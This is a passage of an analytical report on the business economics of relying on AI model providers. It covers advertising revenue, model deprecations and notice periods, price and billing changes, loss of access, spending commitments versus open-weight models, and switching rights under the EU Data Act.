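Sevilla and colleagues estimated that advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users. They multiplied the 900 million weekly users by OpenAI's own projections of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030. The exact products are $1.8 billion and $13.5 billion, which are slightly too high because subscribers on most plans see no advertisements. To reach the top of the range, OpenAI would have to raise its income per free user more than sevenfold in four years. Facebook's revenue per user tripled between 2012 and 2016, from $5.32 to $15.98, so the target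 amount is plausible, but Facebook started from a higher figure. In November, OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $2 billion a year, or about $2 for each of its billion weekly users.

Advertising revenue of $2 per free user covers less than half the 2025 cost of serving that user, while $15 is more than three times that cost. The second comparison favors OpenAI, because free users may send more messages by 2030 and expect better models. If the cost per answer keeps falling, however, OpenAI may be able to provide more answers and better models without spending more.

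ChatGPT's advertising has grown faster than Google's or Facebook's did at the start. Google first earned more than $1 billion a year from advertising in 2003, three years after it launched its AdWords advertising system, and Facebook did so in 2010, six years after its founding. But OpenAI had about a billion weekly users almost from the first advertisement, while Facebook had some 600 million monthly users at the end of 2010. Battelle (2026), who wrote a history of Google, argues in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that OpenAI's growth resembles theirs only if one takes some liberties with the history.

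Advertisers' results are mixed. OpenAI's announcement cites an online shop that, over 28 days, earned three times what it spent on advertisements. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that only days before the announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT advertisements were not performing. Both are selected cases. If the agencies' experience is typical, some of the early revenue came from companies that were trying out a new channel and may not come back.

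#### What advertising changes for users

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), senior OpenAI executive Fidji Simo promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that OpenAI would not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. OpenAI has less reason than Meta to break the second promise, because each extra answer costs it money. By the estimate above, an extra message pays for itself only if advertisements accompany about two answers in five. As answers get cheaper, that proportion falls and OpenAI has more reason to keep people talking.

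In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), Anthropic explains why it refuses to put advertisements in Claude. It says that people tell an assistant things they would not type into a search engine, and that an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude concern sensitive or personal matters. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. A developer that earns from advertisements has a reason to make its assistant look for something to sell, and the user may be unable to tell whether it is doing so. Anthropic thinks that even separate, labelled advertisements would reward a developer for keeping people in the conversation, and that such incentives tend to expand once a company has built revenue targets around them. The last point resembles Doctorow's argument, and the history of Google and Facebook gives it some support.

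The pledge also helps Anthropic compete. It advertised Claude around the Super Bowl with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) finds no sign of an advertising business in the company's October 2026 filing for a share offering. But Anthropic can change this policy, and promises only to explain its reasons if it ever needs to "revisit this approach".

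Keeping the pledge costs Anthropic little at present. If Claude had 100 million free users (a number chosen only for illustration), advertising at OpenAI's 2026 rate of $2 per user would bring in $200 million a year. Anthropic earned about that much every 26 hours in the third quarter.

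## What customers risk by relying on one provider's future models

Users have only Anthropic's word that Claude will stay free of advertising. Business customers depend on their providers in much the same way for better models, tolerable prices and continued access, and so far most have benefited from doing so.

### Better models without a research budget

A company that builds on a closed model shares the cost of developing it with every other customer. The property manager spends $147,000 a year on Astra. OpenAI spent that much on research and development about every five minutes in 2025.

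Often the customer only has to change a model name and test the result. If the software needs changes, OpenAI suggests that customers ask Codex to make them. The new model may also cost less. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and its *Model deprecations* recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token, so a company that spent $90,000 a year on Sonnet 4.5 would pay $60,000 for the same number of tokens. When OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o from its API in February 2026, VentureBeat noted that the newer GPT-5.1 cost less per input token.

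Google sometimes upgrades customers to a newer model without requiring them to change their software. In October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which plans better, writes fewer tokens and costs less, according to Google's changelog for programmers. But the same arrangement lets a provider replace a model the customer was happy with.

### Notice before a model disappears

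Anthropic says it retires old models because they occupy computers that new models need. OpenAI cited reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons in an email to customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*.

The table compares the notice each provider promises in its policy with the notice it gave in particular cases. The two-week minimum for Google's preview models comes from Google's documentation, as a developer cites it in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*.

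| Models | Minimum notice promised | Notice given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| OpenAI, specialised versions | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: 6 months |
| OpenAI, previews | No fixed period, perhaps 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-cyber-preview: almost 3 months |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google, previews | 2 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |
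| Google, generally available | No fixed period | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |

OpenAI allows itself to shut down models faster when safety or compliance requires it, but it has not said that either reason applies to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum complains of a shutdown "without required notice".

Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. It gave about six months when it announced the retirement of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus in the first half of 2025. For every retirement announced since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days. A large company that has to test a replacement and get security approval for it could easily need longer. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon or the Google-managed version of the service have to check those companies' own retirement dates.

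Google changed its plans fastest. On 18 September 2026 it told users of the Gemini 2.5 models that it had not deprecated them and would serve them "until further notice". On 2 November it announced that from 1 December it would send requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, and the changelog shows no earlier warning. Customers lost that model twelve weeks before its introductory price was due to end on 31 December.

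When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Google reroutes requests to another model, which keeps the service running, as customers usually want, but can hide the change. The property manager might not learn that a different model was checking its leases until a lawyer spotted an unfamiliar kind of mistake. Rerouted requests can also fail, because 3.8 Flash rejects some requests that 2.5 Pro accepted.

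Customers have to test each replacement model. The property manager can do this for about $5,000 using saved verdicts. If it adopts each Claude model at release and keeps it until retirement, it repeats the test roughly every 12 to 14 months. If every model lasted only as long as Gemini 3.7 Flash, it would spend $32,500 a year on testing, most of what a year of lease checks costs on GPT-6.2 Sol. That is an extreme case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed available for more than 17 months.

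Retiring a model costs customers more if they have fine-tuned it, because their fine-tuned versions are shut down too. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models after almost six months' notice, and customers who had fine-tuned them had to train new versions on newer models. OpenAI also withdrew its older embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. Customers had to process their documents again with a newer model, and OpenAI offered to pay for that.

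From 6 January 2027, even active customers will no longer be able to create new fine-tuned models through OpenAI's self-service system. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working eight days later. A customer that uses one will have to fine-tune a replacement before 6 January on a model that OpenAI will also retire, rely on prompts alone, or take its training examples elsewhere. In some cases OpenAI will sell dedicated computing capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

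### The end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI's notice periods cover models offered through the API. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had less protection. OpenAI removed the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. Altman assured them they would get plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

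In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas. By January, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but the number was probably higher, since nearly 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

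Some ChatGPT users were emotionally attached to GPT-4o, unlike typical users of business software. They described it as affectionate and complained that GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because of guardrails that OpenAI had added to detect health concerns and discourage such relationships. OpenAI had deliberately removed part of what these users valued. The campaign group #keep4o (2026) accused the company of breaking its promise to give notice. Subscribers could cancel, but they could not move GPT-4o to another host. Business customers could still use most versions of the model through the API for another 11 months.

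### Upgrades that make results worse

A new model can be better on average and still worse at one customer's work. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 3.1 Pro Preview in March 2026, a developer who used it to write scenarios complained on Google's forum that the new version was much worse at writing, especially humour, though probably better at coding and mathematics. This is one person's judgement, without measurements. But few benchmarks test humour, so a provider could make its model worse at it without its scores falling. Google had labelled the old model a preview, which is a warning not to rely on it heavily.

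The provider can also change how a model behaves without replacing it. By April 2026, users of Claude Code were complaining that Claude had become worse. Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a task, from high to medium. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had complained about Claude using too many tokens, according to Gizmodo. He also said Anthropic had announced the change and let people opt out when they opened the program. A default that uses fewer tokens suits someone with routine work and a weekly limit, but harms someone with hard problems who clicked past the message.

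Customers can also lose settings. Many programmers lower a model's "temperature", which controls how much its word choices vary, to get more consistent answers. Anthropic's newest API version rejects any request that contains this setting, and Google has deprecated it. Anthropic tells customers to guide the model through prompts instead. A company that relied on a low temperature has to rewrite its prompts and check that the answers are still consistent enough.

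Customers also depend on a provider's plans for the tools around its models. In June 2026 OpenAI told customers that on 30 November it would close Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, and Evals, where customers could store and run tests of their models. Customers with tests saved in Evals had to move them to other software.

### Changes to prices and billing

Token prices have mostly fallen, but customers' bills can still rise when a provider changes what it charges for. The main example is Anthropic, which moves Enterprise customers from usage allowances to metered tokens when they renew. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* that the new terms also included mandatory monthly spending commitments.

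The effect depends on how heavily staff use the product. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculated that his $200 of personal subscriptions had bought $2,180 worth of tokens at API prices in 30 days, including about $1,200 with Claude Code. He considers himself a moderately heavy user. A company with 20 programmers who each used Claude Code as much as he did would pay about $24,400 a month on the new terms, including $400 for seats.

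Willison had assumed that large companies got discounts like his, and he could not find exactly when the pricing changed. Gizmodo described usage-based pricing as new in April 2026, then corrected its article because Anthropic had introduced it in late 2025. Since reporters and an experienced developer missed the change, some customers probably learned of it only at renewal. Gizmodo attributes such changes to investors who want profits and to rapidly growing demand, which raises developers' costs.

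Google was more open about a larger price rise. It released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and said at launch that these prices would end on 30 November, after which they doubled. For the property manager's lease check, the cost of 40,000 tokens of new input and 6,000 of output rose from 14 cents to 28, which raised the annual cost from $35,000 to $70,000. A buyer who compared providers in mid-November without reading the terms would have relied on a price that lasted less than three weeks.

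Google will also send Gemini 4 Argon customers' requests to Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release. The two models have the same token rates, but Google warns that Carbon may write more reasoning on complex tasks. If it wrote 50% more output tokens, the cost of the lease check would rise to 34 cents, or $85,000 a year. Customers who want to avoid this can choose Gemini 4 Neon, which is cheaper per token and uses fewer tokens.

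### Losing access altogether

In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which had offered its users OpenAI's models for nearly four years. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying those models on 12 November. It also refused to provide any future models, including Astra, which it was about to release.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company decided to cancel its contract with Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. It accuses Twitter of breaking its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided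 for, about 11 weeks.

Cursor had other models to offer, including Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). But programmers who used OpenAI's models inside Cursor had to change either their model or their tool, even though they had no contract with OpenAI and no say in Cursor's sale. Constantin adds that the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to switch, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

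A government can also cut off access. On Friday 12 June 2026, the same week that Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using that model and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Blocking only foreign nationals would probably have been hard to do immediately, because the order applied by nationality rather than location.

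The order cited national security but did not specify the concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as a reversal of US policy. Access later returned, and Anthropic now lists both models as active.

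Few companies are likely to have depended on a model that had been on sale for less than a week, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage. Customers outside the United States are the most exposed, because the leading closed developers are all American.

### A supplier that becomes a competitor

Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. It could still buy Claude, but each purchase helped fund Anthropic, now a competitor that could undercut it.

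Suppose reviewing a set of contracts uses $10 of tokens at Anthropic's list prices. At an 85% gross margin, serving those tokens costs Anthropic about $1.50. Spellbook has to pay $10, less any discount, and then cover its own staff and software. Anthropic could charge $8 for the same review and make money, while Spellbook, if it paid list price, would lose $2 before its other costs. Spellbook can stay in business if lawyers will pay more for what it adds to the model, or if it can do the work with a cheaper model.

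Developers have good reasons to enter their customers' markets. Selling an application lets a developer keep more of what the end customer pays, and it ties that customer to the developer more closely than selling tokens does.

Moving to OpenAI stops Spellbook from paying its new rival, but OpenAI also sells to businesses and could enter the same market. Before its sale, Cursor bought models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with their products, Codex and Claude Code, and it had begun building its own models on open-weight ones. The risk that a supplier becomes a competitor is greatest for companies whose product is mostly a closed model with an interface around it. The property manager faces little of this risk, since AI developers are unlikely to start managing buildings.

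### Models that arrive late

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and gave no date for resuming.

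Customers keep what they already have, and better filters also protect them, for example against criminals who would use a new model to attack their systems. But six weeks is nearly as long as a model typically stays at the top of the rankings, so a company that buys only from Anthropic could spend that time using a model weaker than other developers' best.

The loss is larger for a customer that has planned around the next release. Suppose the property manager expects a 2027 model to negotiate routine leases without a lawyer approving each draft, which would save $20,000 a month. A six-week delay would cost it $30,000, plus whatever it spends to keep lawyers it had planned to move to other work. It has no claim against Anthropic for either sum.

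### What a buyer can hold a developer to

A buyer could enforce a vendor's roadmap only if the contract specified the future model's performance, price and release date. A developer rarely knows all of these before training ends, so promising them would be reckless. A binding release date would also give the developer a reason to sell the model before finishing its safety tests.

Developers put some narrower promises in writing. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it may retire each current model, usually a year after release. The date for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. These dates are the most useful promise for planning, because a customer that adopts a model at release can expect about a year before it has to switch to another. Anthropic calls the dates tentative, though it kept Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on sale for at least a year. It has also promised to preserve the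 weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again someday, but this gives customers no right to use them in the meantime.

Google Cloud promises less. It announces a model's retirement date only after it has released the next stable version, and it blocks new users a month before that date. It also offers model names that always point to the newest stable version, so customers who use these names accept each upgrade in advance.

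A provider can rewrite these published policies unless the customer's own contract repeats them. Large buyers can negotiate such terms, but Cursor's custom contract gave OpenAI the right to leave. The imbalance is clearest in minimum spending commitments. If the property manager promises to spend $120,000 a year for two years, it owes the money even if the next model arrives late or handles its leases badly.

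## Choosing between commitment, several providers and open weights

A company with a large bill can save millions of dollars in discounts by committing to a minimum spend. It can instead stay uncommitted to keep the option of moving between providers, or run an open-weight model that no provider can withdraw.

### The cost of each choice over three years

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a closed model at list prices and will need the same work done for three years. Its provider offers a 20% discount for a three-year commitment, which cuts the total from $30 million to $24 million. All the figures in this comparison are illustrative.

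Without a commitment, the company pays $30 million if nothing changes. If after a year it switches to a rival that offers the same work for 40% less, and moving costs $1 million, it pays $23 million in total. An open-weight model would cost $4 million a year for hosting and $2 million for the staff to run it.

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at a 20% discount | $8m | $8m | $8m | $24m |
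| Stay uncommitted, no better offer | $10m | $10m | $10m | $30m |
| Stay uncommitted, move to a rival after a year | $10m | $7m | $6m | $23m |
| Run an open-weight model | $6m | $6m | $6m | $18m |

If the rival makes its offer with probability *p*, the expected cost of staying uncommitted is 30 − 7*p* million dollars. The commitment costs $24 million, so refusing the discount saves money on average only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 0.86. With a discount of 10%, the commitment costs $27 million and the threshold falls to about 0.43.

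The choice depends on the timing of the offer as well as its probability. If the offer came after six months, moving would save $9 million, so refusing the 20% discount, worth $6 million, would pay off only if the probability of the offer were above 0.67. If it came after two years, moving would save only $3 million, and the commitment would be cheaper even if the company knew the offer was coming.

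The company also has to act on the offer. In Menlo's 2025 survey, only 11% of builders had switched provider in the previous year. If a better offer is 90% likely but the company would accept it only half the time, *p* is 0.45. But an uncommitted company can benefit from a rival's offer without switching. If its provider cut the annual price to $6.5 million to keep the account, the company would pay the same $23 million as if it had switched.

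A shorter commitment can be a good compromise. Suppose the provider offers 10% off for committing one year at a time. The company pays $27 million if no rival appears and $22 million if one does. In either case, this is less than it would pay without a commitment. The expected cost is also lower than that of the three-year commitment if *p* is above 0.6.

### Paying for work the company does not need

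These calculations assume that the provider's own prices stay the same. If those prices fall, the company can lose by committing even if no rival makes an offer, because it has promised to spend a set amount of money, not to buy a set amount of work.

Suppose list prices fall 30% a year and the company's workload does not change. An uncommitted buyer pays $10 million, then $7 million, then $4.9 million, or $21.9 million in total. The committed buyer pays $24 million. After its 20% discount, its work costs only $5.6 million in the second year and $3.9 million in the third, so about $6.5 million of the $24 million goes to usage it does not need.

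Staying uncommitted becomes cheaper once prices fall by more than about 22% a year, and Anthropic's have recently fallen faster than that.

A growing company may use the extra tokens. The company in the example would use up its commitment if it gave the model 43% more work in the second year than in the first, and about twice the first year's work in the third. Many large customers have increased their use far more than that. A company whose workload depends on something the model does not affect, such as the number of leases it signs, would probably waste the money. It could ask for a lower minimum of about $4 million a year, or for a minimum that falls with the list price.

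### What a second provider is worth

A company without a spending commitment can send each kind of work to the cheapest model that does it well. In the lease example, GPT-6.2 Sol cost 28% as much as Astra. If the company moved 40% of its work from Astra to a model at that relative price, its annual bill would fall from $10 million to $7.1 million. Over three years it would pay $21.3 million plus the cost of testing, less than it would pay under the commitment. A company that had promised to spend $8 million a year would gain nothing from the same change unless it had new work to use up the rest of that amount.

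Keeping a second provider ready also costs money. Suppose the company spends $200,000 a year running its tests on a rival's model and maintaining the connection, and that this cuts the cost of a later move from $1 million to $300,000. Over three years, it spends $600,000 for a chance to save $700,000. On price alone, that is worthwhile only if the chance of moving is again at least about 86%.

The better reason to keep a backup is insurance. If losing access to its main model would cost the company $100,000 a day, and a tested backup would restore service in two days instead of 30, the backup would save $2.8 million. Paying $200,000 a year for it would be worthwhile if the chance of losing access were above about 7% a year. A backup is worth much more when access ends without warning, as it did for Anthropic's Fable 5 customers in June 2026, than when customers have time to prepare, as Cursor's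 users did in the 11 weeks before they lost OpenAI's models.

A second American provider may not help if the US government restricts foreign access to several companies' models at once. A European or Asian company could guard against that by keeping an open-weight model that it has already downloaded and tested.

### Running an open-weight model

At $18 million, the open-weight model costs $6 million less than the three-year commitment. It is the better choice if its weaker performance costs the company less than $2 million a year in mistakes, extra checking and work the company can no longer give to a model.

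That saving is small for work where mistakes are expensive. At 59 cents each, $10 million buys about 17 million lease checks on Astra, so saving $2 million means saving less than 12 cents a check. If a lawyer who earns $100 an hour needs half an hour to fix a mistake, each mistake costs $50, and the savings would disappear if the weaker model made one more such mistake in every 425 checks. For sorting emails, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, the company could accept many more mistakes.

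The choice also depends on the company's size. If hosting costs 40% of the closed model's list price and staff cost $2 million regardless of volume, open weights are cheaper than the discounted closed model only for companies with a bill above $5 million. A smaller company can pay a host by the token to run an open-weight model, and the host spreads its staff costs over many customers.

The $4 million for hosting is a cautious estimate. Moonshot charges a quarter of Astra's token rates for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so tokens that cost $10 million with Astra would cost $2.5 million with Kimi. The other $1.5 million allows for idle computers and for a weaker model that needs more tokens to do the same job.

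A company that runs an open-weight model itself takes over work that a closed developer does for its customers. It has to secure enough computing for busy hours, repair faults, protect the system from attack and filter harmful requests. Its staff also have to watch for new releases, test them on the company's work and install them. The best open-weight models still trail closed ones by several months. In return, the company decides when to upgrade, so it can keep a working model for years and never has to test a replacement because a developer has retired the old one.

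A customer that uses open-weight models still depends on their makers for improvements. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Makers therefore release weights mainly for longer-term benefits, such as attracting programmers to build on their models. A maker that stops expecting those benefits has good reason to stop releasing weights.

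Makers can also change the licence. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and let European companies use it on the same terms as others. Two months later, its licence for Llama 3.2 barred companies based in the European Union from using the versions that could read images. A change like this usually affects only new models, so companies can keep using the ones they have, but they may have to get their next upgrade from another maker.

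### Evidence on the savings

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what companies could save. It uses OpenRouter's records for the summer of 2025, when closed models handled most of the tokens despite their much higher prices.

For each closed model in each week, one study of OpenRouter looked for an open model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price, then calculated what users would have saved by switching. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2. Switching wherever possible would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and the method for choosing replacements. The study's preferred estimate for the whole market for model APIs is a saving of $24.8 billion a year.

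The estimated savings are better read as a measure of how much customers pay for things that benchmarks leave out. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that reliability, brand, switching costs and reluctance to use foreign models may all explain why customers choose closed models, and that they cannot separate these effects with their data. Most of the open models that beat closed ones were Chinese, and some companies' security staff would not approve them. The calculation leaves out the cost of testing and switching models, and it extrapolates from a service that handled just under 1% of the market. Some of the savings do not depend on open weights, because users could have moved to a better and cheaper closed model.

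The 2025 figures are also out of date for OpenRouter. Tunguz (2026) reported that open-weight models accounted for 69% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week. If they still cost about a sixth as much as closed models, they made up about a quarter of spending. So programmers who can switch easily have moved much of their volume to open-weight models, though probably the cheaper part of it. Ramp's records show no comparable move among businesses in general.

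*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that switching costs slow the move to open-weight models but do not prevent it when the price difference is large enough. For the $10 million company, saving $6 million over three years would justify spending $1 million to switch, but a company with a $100,000 bill would save too little to pay for the tests.

### Second sourcing

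A closed developer can make a long commitment less risky for its customers by letting another company supply the same product, which is called second sourcing. Customers who have to spend money to adopt a new product know that the seller can raise its price afterwards, and some will refuse to adopt it. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can therefore profit from inviting this competition.

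Suppose a model is worth $10 million a year to a company for two years, and serving the company costs the developer $3 million a year. The company must first pay to build its software around the model. In the second year, a sole supplier can charge the full $10 million because the company has already paid for the software. With a second supplier, competition pushes the price down to $3 million.

| Cost of adopting the model | Second supplier in year 2? | Most the company will pay in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Developer's profit |
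|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | No | $4m | $10m | $8m |
| $6m | Yes | $11m | $3m | $8m |
| $12m | No | −$2m | $10m | None, because there is no sale |
| $12m | Yes | $5m | $3m | $2m |

When adoption costs $6 million, the developer can make up for the high later price with a low first one, so a second supplier doesn't change its profit. When adoption costs $12 million, a developer without a second supplier would have to pay the company $2 million to start. Paying people to adopt a product attracts customers who take the money and never use it, so in practice there is no sale. If the developer arranges for a second supplier, it can sell at $5 million in the first year and make a profit. This matches Farrell and Gallini's finding that a second supplier raises profits only when adoption costs are large.

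Anthropic sells Claude through several cloud companies, but this does little to limit the price. Nagle and Yue found that Claude Sonnet 4 had the same price on Anthropic's own service, Amazon's and Google's, and they infer that Anthropic set it. By contrast, 16 competing providers offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. Buying Claude through a second cloud protects a customer only if the first breaks down or becomes hard to deal with, because Anthropic still controls the model.

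A closed developer could offer customers some of the security of open weights by promising to release a model's weights when it retires the model. Customers could then keep using the model, and the developer could not charge much more than a host would for the same capability. The developer would give up less than it seems, since open-weight models usually match an old closed model within months anyway. But a developer cannot recall published weights if criminals misuse them, and some may refuse for that reason alone.

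Even a real second source may cover only one generation of a product. Intel let AMD make the type of processor in IBM's first personal computer, which gave IBM another supplier. Intel then refused to share the design of its 386 processor, introduced in 1985.

### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

Customers in the European Union may also have a legal right to switch providers under the Data Act, which has given cloud customers this right since September 2025. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, and during that time it must keep the service running and help the customer take its data out. It can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, it cannot charge for the switch.

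#### Whether the Act covers AI models

The Act applies to services that give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources, which they can scale up or down themselves. The European Commission's non-binding *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) explains that this includes software with those features but not a service that people use simply to listen to music.

In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, published on an Oxford University law blog, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci applies this test to AI. He argues that a model API that companies pay for by the token would be difficult to exclude from the Act, and that the Act covers models hosted by cloud companies even more clearly. A consumer chatbot is probably outside the Act because its users pay for answers, not computing. Business versions of chatbots fall in between, and are more likely to be covered if administrators can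 control storage, access and fine-tuned models.

At least one developer appears to accept that the Act applies to it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the terms of the French developer Mistral give business customers in the EU switching rights under the Act for agreements made since 12 September 2025. The Act's scope will stay uncertain until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it.

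#### What the customer can take

Even if the Act covers model services, the ban on switching charges will save most AI customers very little. Moving the text of 17 million lease checks, about three terabytes, would cost about $280 at a typical cloud price of nine cents a gigabyte. Customers would still have to pay the larger costs of testing and rebuilding, and *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that a company may have to pay two providers during the move. A company that uses two providers permanently may still have to pay to move data between them.

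The Act entitles customers to the data they put in and the output they received, so the property manager could take its leases, answers and visible messages with it. But providers do not have to hand over trade secrets or rebuild a customer's system elsewhere. OpenAI would probably argue that its models' hidden reasoning is a trade secret, and no customer could claim the weights of a fine-tuned closed model. The most useful right may be the right to information, because providers have to identify services that are very complex or costly to leave, and a buyer can ask for this before it signs.

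#### Leaving a commitment early

For the $10 million company, the main question is whether the Act would let it out of its three-year contract. Lawyers disagree. DLA Piper's *Understanding switching rights under the Data Act* (2025) treats the Act as giving customers a right to terminate regardless of what the contract says. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have its data moved.

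A customer that can leave may still have to pay a penalty, because the EU Data Act allows proportionate penalties for early termination. DLA Piper argues that a provider's claim for an unmet minimum purchase should count as such a penalty. Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) expects disputes over whether these fees, and demands to repay discounts, are proportionate. Pending amendments would state the right to charge proportionate penalties in the Act's main provisions. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed their position on the amendments in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

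The right to leave early would be worth something only if the penalty were small enough. Suppose the company commits, pays $8 million in the first year and then receives the rival's offer. Staying for the remaining two years would cost $16 million. Leaving would cost $13 million before any penalty, made up of $12 million for the rival and $1 million for the move, so it would save money only if the penalty were below $3 million. If the company still owed the full $16 million, it would stay. If it only had to repay the first year's $2 million discount, it would leave and pay $23 million in all, the same as if it had never committed. A company that could rely on a penalty limited to repaying the discount would have no reason to refuse the discount.
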